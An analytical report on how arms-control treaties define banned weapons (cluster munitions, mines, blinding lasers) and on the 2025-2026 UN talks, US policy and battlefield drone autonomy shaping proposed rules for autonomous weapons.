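A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or wounded at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87 per cent of them civilians.

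Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons. But Article 2, which the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall quotes in *Convention on cluster munitions*, excludes any munition that has all of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
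- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Two artillery shells that meet these conditions are the German SMArt 155, which Rheinmetall helps to make, and the Swedish and French Bonus. Each shell releases two submunitions high above the target area. They spin as they fall, and their sensors scan the ground below in a narrowing spiral. If a submunition detects something that matches an armoured vehicle, it fires a slug of metal through the vehicle's thin roof. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself. Both shells were already in service when the talks began, so the negotiators seem to have written the exemption to fit them.

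The article gives two humanitarian reasons for the exemption: avoiding "indiscriminate area effects" and avoiding the danger from unexploded submunitions. An older American shell, the M483A1, scatters 88 bomblets that have no sensors. If one in twenty fails, the shell leaves about four live bomblets on the ground. A Bonus shell can leave at most two live submunitions, and they would have to fail in several ways at once to stay dangerous.

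The negotiators could have set a maximum failure rate instead, and some governments hoped to keep self-destructing bomblets, of which the Israeli M85 was the best known. Its supporters claimed that only about 1 per cent failed, but researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid examined strikes in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and estimated about 10 per cent. Failure rates depend on the ground, the weather and the age of the weapon, whereas an inspector can open a shell and count the bomblets.

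The United States stayed outside the convention but did set a maximum failure rate. In 2008 its Defense Department promised that from 2019 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it didn't have enough replacements.

A weapon must meet all five conditions to be exempt. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 warheads with sensors and self-destruct mechanisms. These features serve the purpose of some of the conditions, but the bomb releases too many warheads to be exempt. Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads from these bombs in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition had used them.

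The convention's parties have complied well with the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008, and Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026) counts 42 parties that have destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions in total. This was a sacrifice for Britain, France and Germany, which had large stocks. Most cluster munition casualties in 2025 were in Ukraine, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the convention.

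The exemption covers the SMArt 155, which is arguably an autonomous weapon system because the gunner chooses an area and the submunition picks the vehicle. In 2008 the drafters treated this ability to pick targets as a humanitarian advantage. But the convention sets no standard for how well a submunition must distinguish a tank from a tractor. A rocket that released nine small attack drones with image recognition would apparently also be exempt if each drone was heavy enough and could disable itself.

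### Mines for people and mines for vehicles

The Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines and allows anti-vehicle mines. The two types usually differ physically. A few kilograms of pressure typically set off an anti-personnel mine, while many anti-vehicle mines need more than a hundred, so an adult can usually walk across an anti-vehicle mine without harm.

In 1996 the CCW's revised protocol on mines defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode near a person, much like the wording on incendiary weapons. Campaigners worried that a government could relabel a mine that reacted to both people and vehicles as primarily anti-vehicle. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty learned from that definition and left out "primarily" a year later.

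The treaty makes one exception that has caused trouble, for the anti-handling devices that armies often fit to anti-vehicle mines. These devices detonate the mine if an enemy soldier tries to lift or disarm it. Because they react to a person by design, the treaty would otherwise have banned many anti-vehicle mines. It defines the exempt devices as those that react to an attempt to tamper with a mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

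Parties have disagreed ever since about anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off by accident. A farmer might brush against a tripwire, or knock over a tilt rod, an upright stick meant to catch the underside of a tank. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many governments argue that any mine a person can set off this way is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its manufacturer calls it. Britain, France, Japan and a few others have held that the treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines at all. The first reading fits better with the word "intentionally", which would otherwise add little to the treaty. But the treaty has no court to settle this, so each government can follow its own view.

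Mines that a soldier sets off by command are also legal, because a person's presence doesn't detonate them. The American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, can work this way. Attaching a tripwire takes a few minutes and makes it a forbidden weapon.

A weapon can also fall outside two related treaties. The cluster convention "does not apply to mines" (United Nations copy of the text), and the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so neither treaty bans bombs that scatter only anti-vehicle mines. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a campaigners' report with evidence that the United States may have scattered such mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. Neither country belongs to either treaty, so the exemptions made no legal difference in that case.

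### Leaving the treaties

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It said it needed every available means to defend itself against Russia, although it had no cluster munitions when it decided to leave.

Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. Finland destroyed about a million anti-personnel mines after joining in 2012. It plans to start making a million new ones in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million.

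Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the governments mainly wanted to show determination, since mines add little to their defences and endanger their own people. This may be partly right, but the scale of the Polish and Finnish plans suggests that their armies expect to use the mines. Russian minefields, which combined anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, had done much to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023.

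Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and the other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. It couldn't withdraw either, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the country is fighting a war. The National reports that Ukraine has been making and using anti-personnel mines, including some it 3D-prints or drops from drones. The withdrawal rule was meant to stop parties from leaving when the ban mattered most, but it also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave before a war starts.

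The treaty lets its parties keep anti-vehicle mines and command-detonated mines, but the five governments decided that these were not enough. Their decision did not result from a loose definition. Better wording could have settled the dispute over tripwires, but it could not have removed Finland's fears about neighboring Russia.

The treaty still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties. The country figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

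### Blinding lasers

CCW Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers. It handles weapons with mixed purposes better than Protocol III does, because it covers laser weapons for which blinding is the "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". A government therefore can't avoid the ban by adding a second function to a blinding laser. Similar wording in Protocol III would have covered any phosphorus shell designed partly to burn people, but not one designed only for smoke.

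Besides dazzlers, the protocol permits the lasers that tanks and aircraft use to measure distance or guide bombs. These can also damage eyes, so users must take feasible precautions, but blinding someone as a side effect of legitimate use doesn't violate the ban.

Permitted lasers have caused some disputes. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser. China said its crew had used a handheld speed detector and a green pointer. The protocol would probably have allowed the equipment described in either account, unless it was designed to cause permanent blindness.

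The ICRC regards the protocol as proof that early action works. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* says that the protocol prohibited these lasers "before their use became widespread". In 1995 a Chinese company was already offering for sale a laser that could blind people, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical sights, which could also have blinded people. The army cancelled its laser in October 1995, the same month that states adopted the protocol.

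It is hard to know how much the wording mattered, because blinding lasers were not very useful. Smoke and fog weaken a laser beam, and goggles can block it if their maker knows the wavelength. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The United States did not join the protocol until 2009 and fielded no blinding laser before then, which suggests weak demand. But the Defense Department had adopted its own ban in 1995, so revulsion may also have contributed.

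The wording probably explains why states accepted the protocol better than it explains why they obeyed it. A ban on every laser that can blind would have covered rangefinders, and no state with a modern army would have signed it. Scharre and Lamberth also credit the ban's clear focal point, which helped, but the ban has never had to restrain a state that badly wanted the weapon.

### Which wording leaked least

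Exemptions based on design features have created the fewest loopholes so far. The cluster convention's criteria left parties little room to argue about whether their weapons were banned, and several gave up weapons they valued. But a list of features can go out of date, because engineers may later build a weapon that has every listed feature without the advantages the drafters expected those features to bring.

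Bans based on target type worked almost as well when the weapons differed physically. Anti-personnel mines, for example, need a few kilograms of pressure to detonate, while anti-vehicle mines need a hundred. These bans had gaps where one fuse could react to both people and vehicles. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also distinguish weapons by target, but the difference would be in software and might be only a setting.

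A weapon's purpose is a less reliable basis for deciding what to ban. The two protocols that use it had very different results, partly because Protocol III includes the word "primarily" and partly because the weapons they permit cause different harm. In normal use, a dazzler rarely blinds anyone permanently, but a phosphorus shell scatters burning material on the people below, causing the harm that Protocol III was meant to limit.

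Bans that define a weapon by its effect are the hardest to avoid by relabelling the weapon, but they have been tested the least. The CCW's ban on weapons that injure with undetectable fragments has held, though hardly any army wanted such a weapon. When many munitions produce the effect, as with fire, governments have preferred a narrower definition that lets them keep those munitions.

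## The proposed two-tier rules for autonomous weapons

Parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a protocol. Many of them now favour a two-tier scheme that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict how armed forces use the rest. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on the elements of a possible instrument, but they had left out or removed most of the rules that would have changed existing law.

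### What each tier would contain

In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly and those whose effects are unpredictable, meaning that users cannot adequately foresee or control them. All other autonomous weapons would go into the lower tier. Armed forces could use them, but only against certain types of target, within a limited area and time, on a limited scale and in certain situations.

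The SMArt 155, an artillery shell exempt from the ban on cluster munitions, would fall well within the lower tier because it searches only briefly, over a small area, and only for armoured vehicles. A small drone that hunts infantry by itself would fall in the upper tier, even if it flew only briefly.

The lower-tier limits are meant to keep a weapon's behaviour close to what its user expected. An officer who has just watched a road can predict fairly well who will be on it in the next ten minutes, but not who will be there tomorrow. A cap on engagements limits the damage when the prediction is wrong. If a weapon misidentified one target in twenty, a mission with two engagements would include a mistaken strike about one time in ten, while a mission with forty would include two on average.

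Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, defines the upper tier slightly differently. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), it wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The second category could include a weapon that behaves predictably but that nobody can call back.

### Why the ICRC singles out people

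IHL allows armies to attack enemy soldiers, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid something that is now legal. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such weapons would pose a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic battle. Soldiers gain legal protection as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that searches for human shapes or uniforms would have to detect this, and one that couldn't recognise surrender might in effect give "no quarter" (leave no survivors), which IHL also prohibits.

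The ICRC also worries about who else would use these weapons. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might buy or modify them. A treaty could make these weapons harder to obtain by reducing the number of factories that make them, although it wouldn't stop criminals directly.

Objects can also gain and lose protection. Under IHL, an object may become a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a bus becomes one only while soldiers are using it. In the ICRC's example, a bus carries troops but returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes, and it would still look the same to the weapon's sensors.

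Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, avoids most of this problem. Any tank a weapon finds an hour after being programmed will probably still be a lawful target. But the crew may be surrendering, or the tank may be parked beside a clinic, so the limits on area and time are still needed.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This is almost the wording of the Mine Ban Treaty, but it applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way. An army therefore could not avoid the ban by buying a drone sold as an anti-vehicle weapon and using it against infantry. Conversion would still be easy, since the drone might need only new software to recognise people.

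### What the rolling text lost

In 2024, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch began drafting a "rolling text". The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), sets out the main rules in Box III. Paragraph 1 prohibits autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). Paragraph 2 prohibits using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The draft does not ban targeting people.

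Paragraph 7 contains the lower tier. Under 7B, states should restrict the types of target that a weapon can attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. The text gives no figures for these limits, so a commander could choose an area of one square kilometre or a thousand. Under 7E, states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

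The ICRC later cited 7E as an earlier version of its own limit to military objectives by nature, but 7E's wording is looser. "Military objects" is not a standard term in IHL, which distinguishes "military objectives" from "civilian objects". A government could argue that a bus is a military object while it carries troops.

The scheme had considerable support despite these weaknesses. By November 2025, 42 CCW parties had accepted the previous version as a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025). The 42 included several countries with large arms industries, such as France, Germany and Italy. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties.

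The chair circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July 2026. The draft dropped the limit to military objects but added a requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted the limit restored and considered the new requirement essential, because it spelled out what the ban on unpredictable effects would mean in practice.

The last session began on 31 August. On 3 September the chair issued a revised draft that omitted a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it is treaty language, but that replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil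 regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

Further cuts followed the next day. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to provisions that most countries supported. The final version omits ethical considerations, all references to design and development, and the requirement that weapons be predictable and explainable. It also refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general, which includes human rights law. The group adopted the report by consensus late that night. The report is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

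| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Yes | Yes | Apparently |
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No | No |
| Limit to military objects | Yes, as "should" | No | No |
| Rule on manufacture and transfer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weapons must be predictable and explainable | Not in these words | Yes | No |

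The ban on unpredictable effects seems to have survived. In a statement on the last evening, Türkiye still listed paragraph 32, which was the ban's number in the July draft, among the obligations in the text.

The group did agree on a useful definition. According to the UN transcript, the chair explained that evening that it covers any weapon that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself. The group had rejected definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. This avoided the problem with the protocol on incendiary weapons, which a state can evade by describing a shell as a smoke round.

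The definition appears to leave out weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. A weapon set to find any tank is covered, because it selects which tanks to attack. This distinction is sensible, but an officer might avoid the definition by describing every vehicle in a district as one formation, since the chair's explanation doesn't set a maximum size.

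### Does the text only restate existing law?

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It said that the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect duties each state already has, and that the references to human control set no new standard. Supporters of a treaty worry that this reading of the report is correct.

An army that already follows IHL carefully would have to change almost nothing under the prohibitions in the December text. IHL already outlaws weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also forbids attacks on civilians, and paragraph 3 of Box III repeats that ban. Paragraph 2 applies only "as required by IHL". The protocol on blinding lasers went further, since it banned a weapon that a soldier could aim precisely at a lawful target.

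The army would have more to do under the lower tier. IHL requires feasible precautions but sets no explicit limit on how long a weapon may search or how many targets it may attack by itself. Under the December text, states "should" limit both, ensure they can deactivate a weapon or that it disables itself, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement. Because the text uses "should", these measures would be hard to enforce even in a treaty.

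The rule on legal reviews is a partial exception. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, but the United States and Türkiye are not parties. A firm duty to carry out these reviews would arguably be new for them, and Türkiye specified that it would do so only in accordance with its own obligations.

Restating the law can still be useful if the text explains how it applies to software. At the group's March session, the ICRC said the text was meant partly to do this and partly to add new measures. Some delegations opposed terms such as "human control" because they do not appear in IHL (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards can deal with today's problems. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

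The requirement for predictable and explainable weapons would have provided some of that explanation. Armies now have to anticipate a weapon's effects, but each can decide how much testing this takes and whether anyone needs to understand why the software chose a target. Türkiye's reading therefore seems mostly correct for the adopted report, but it would not be correct for the ICRC's full scheme. The scheme's ban on targeting people and its limit to military objectives by nature would both forbid attacks that IHL now permits, which probably explains why neither made it into the report.

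### The case for relying on existing law

Russia set out its view a week after the experts finished, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that IHL fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war.

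The best argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes shoot civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, none of which affect software. If engineers built a weapon that distinguished combatants from civilians better than a frightened conscript does, the ICRC's proposal would still forbid it, and civilians might die as a result. International humanitarian law is more flexible because it applies the same tests to an attack whatever technology the attacker used.

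The argument depends on software that can recognise surrender and injury in the confusion of battle. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, considers the risk of misidentification "incredibly high" with current technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. States could revise a ban if the software improves, but a state that relies on existing law can deploy the weapon before the software is good enough. That state also conducts its own legal review, which it usually doesn't publish.

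The United States objects to the term "human control". In March it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations considered too weak. The American wording has some logic, since a soldier can lawfully fire a missile that nobody can steer or recall. The soldier exercises judgement about where to fire it. But a commander who honestly trusted bad software might satisfy a test of good faith. A rule requiring control would at least make the army show that it could limit what the weapon did.

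In early October 2026 the United States proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument. Governments can agree to such an instrument without ratification, and powerful states may be more willing to join it. The need for five years is less clear, because the experts had already agreed on most of a text.

Israel also opposes binding rules. It argued in earlier talks that IHL is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. All three countries have advanced programmes that new rules might restrict, so their legal position also suits their military interests, though that doesn't make the legal argument wrong.

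### China's five conditions

China wants two tiers as well, but its upper tier would be nearly empty. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It is powerful enough to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its mission.
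- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the situation or target.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Few weapons, if any, would meet all the conditions for the ban. A drone that hunts infantry by itself fails the third condition if its operator can call it off. An old-fashioned sea mine could meet the first four, because it may sink any ship that touches it and nobody can switch it off, but it doesn't learn, which the ban also requires. A drone that learned during its mission would still be outside the ban if it attacked only tanks.

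A weapon that met every condition of this ban would threaten the army that released it as much as the enemy. International humanitarian law already prohibits such a weapon as indiscriminate, so China would give up nothing by accepting the ban.

Under China's strict standard, acceptable weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A SMArt 155 artillery shell fails this test because nobody can recall it once it is fired, but it clearly isn't unacceptable under the five conditions either. The paper leaves such weapons between the two tiers.

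The best argument for China's approach is that all the major powers might accept a very narrow ban, which states could widen later. Unlike Russia and the United States, China supports a binding treaty in principle, though only "when conditions are ripe". Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes this phrase from Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who calls China's ambiguity calculated. China has not explained which conditions it means, so it can support a treaty without having to accept one.

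### The November conference

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine countries that abstained.

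The result was almost the same as in 2023, when the committee voted 164 to 5 with eight abstentions, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. But the 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) went a little further by asking CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

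About 100 of the 163 countries supported legally binding rules within a short time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that the conference launch negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a mandate to finish negotiations within a year.

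The conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled at once because Russia blocked the agenda, demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported Russia. Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to prevent the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine during the conference. Some formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute, and the parties reached a deal only after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

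Countries at UN talks agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, the Associated Press reported (via WFTV). The seven states had wanted to "negotiate" one, but some delegations rejected that word. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, explained the dispute to reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The word "elaborate" lets governments draft rules together without admitting that they are writing a treaty.

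The new mandate is still a step forward. The 2021 review conference failed to agree on any steps towards new law, and the previous mandate, from 2023, asked experts only for "elements of an instrument". According to Anews, the experts may now recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. But both the experts and the meeting that would have to adopt the protocol decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it at either stage.

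Thoeni expected the talks to clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" (IHL) and which can only be regulated. This keeps the two tiers but may narrow the tier of banned weapons. If states ban only what IHL already rules out, the proposed ban on weapons that target people will fail unless its supporters can show that such weapons are almost bound to break the law. That may be why the ICRC makes this argument.

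The procedural quarrel at the conference also kept the parties from reviewing how governments are carrying out the convention's existing protocols, at a time when civilian casualties are rising.

### Routes outside the convention

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to start a new process outside the CCW that no single country could block. Stop Killer Robots had already called for negotiations with "all those who are willing".

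Governments have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before. After the CCW produced only a weak protocol on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to separate talks, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty the next year. Norway began a similar process in 2007, after CCW parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and it produced a treaty in 2008. Both treaties are stricter than anything CCW parties had agreed by consensus, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

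The General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days. China abstained but joined seven years later, so a country that doesn't support a treaty at first may still join it later. The Assembly also set up the talks that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

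An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would probably start without the United States, Russia and Israel. It could still discourage manufacturers in member states and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. The possibility of such a treaty might also put pressure on the CCW talks, since a state that blocks consensus there would lose its influence over the text if negotiations moved elsewhere. But Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Britain describes the CCW as uniquely suited to the subject. Some states that supported negotiations in the CCW might not join them in another forum.

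Countries that fear an attack would find a stricter treaty hardest to accept. Of the five that decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, only Finland was among the 42 parties that endorsed the rolling text in November 2025. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require these governments to give up another way of stopping infantry while Russia remained free to use it.

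## How the degree of human control changes in the field

The two-tier proposals classify weapons by how much a person still decides, but this can change after an army buys the weapon. Software may take over when a pilot loses the radio link, an update may let a drone choose its own targets, and an officer may approve targets too quickly to check them. The United States has published unusually detailed rules for such weapons, while Ukraine and Russia have gone furthest in making drones more autonomous during a war.

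### The Pentagon's categories

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons as follows:

| Category | What the weapon does once activated | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator selected | No |
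| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets while an operator can stop it | Yes, unless it defends bases, ships or vehicles and attacks only equipment |
| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and engages targets by itself | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment |

The directive bans none of these. It requires three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Exempt weapons go through the ordinary purchasing rules. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

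The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander could exercise entirely before launch. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. One told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision.

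As of 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would make the Pentagon tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon doesn't comment on reviews of particular weapons, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon granted any waivers in 2025 or 2026.

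In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that people can monitor and correct, but also for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon was still working on the revision later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report.

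### Where known weapons fit

Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx belong in the supervised category. In automatic mode, the Phalanx finds an incoming missile by radar and fires at it within seconds, while a sailor watches and can switch it off. The directive exempts this use from senior review because the gun protects a crewed ship and shoots at objects rather than people.

Supervision helps only if the operator has time to notice a mistake and is willing to overrule the machine. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

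Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a radar transmitter and then dives into it without further orders. The operator chooses an area and a type of target but not a particular radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls the Harpy arguably autonomous by the Pentagon directive's definition.

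Drones with terminal guidance, which steer themselves only for the final approach, are usually semi-autonomous. An operator flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 to a target and selected it. The drone could then follow that target even if it lost its link to the operator.

The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, is harder to classify. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has advertised it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The armed forces therefore seem to use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

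The American categories depend heavily on intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator selected, whereas the definition in the UN talks covers any weapon that can select targets on its own. The Altius could therefore be semi-autonomous under the American policy but autonomous under the UN definition. A test of capability is harder to evade, but it also covers weapons that their owners never use autonomously.

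The directive is clearer than the UN definition about what counts as a group of targets, because it expressly says that a whole model of tank doesn't. But it doesn't settle a case described in Just Security, in which a swarm is sent against a formation of tanks that scatters during the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the directive allows the drones to then search for the individual tanks.

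### How jamming pushed drones towards autonomy

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by video from its camera. Jammers near the front block the radio link, and even without jamming the signal often fails when the drone drops behind a hill or a building. Both problems are worst just before impact.

Ukrainian engineers responded with software that guides the drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The program then finds the same shape in each new video frame and steers towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its module can take over for roughly the last 500 metres. Auterion, an American-Swiss company, says its own can do so for up to a kilometre. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those distances in 18 and 36 seconds, during which the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

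Independent observers have fairly good figures for drones without this help. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone unit, counted hits in 43 per cent of the unit's flights.

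The evidence for guided drones is weaker. The Fourth Law claims that its module makes strikes two to four times as successful. A fourfold gain is possible only where pilots succeed at most 25 per cent of the time, and Watling and Reynolds' range goes up to 40 per cent. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised success from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. Her account relied heavily on people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, and her starting figure is about half of Watling and Reynolds' estimate. The software very probably helps, but nobody seems to have published enough strike records to show by how much.

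Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones in total. In 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. By comparison, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in 2026, reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. It also describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine.

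One mission can mix the two kinds of control, as in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. How much a person decided could therefore differ between drones, depending on when each lost its signal.

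### Drones that find their own targets

Some later drones reportedly need no marked target. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told the journalist David Hambling that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked targets without an operator on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence has said that Russia's V2U, which appeared in early 2025, can find, choose and attack targets without a radio link. The first claim comes from the drone's manufacturer and the second from a government at war with Russia, although Ukraine has been able to examine V2U wreckage.

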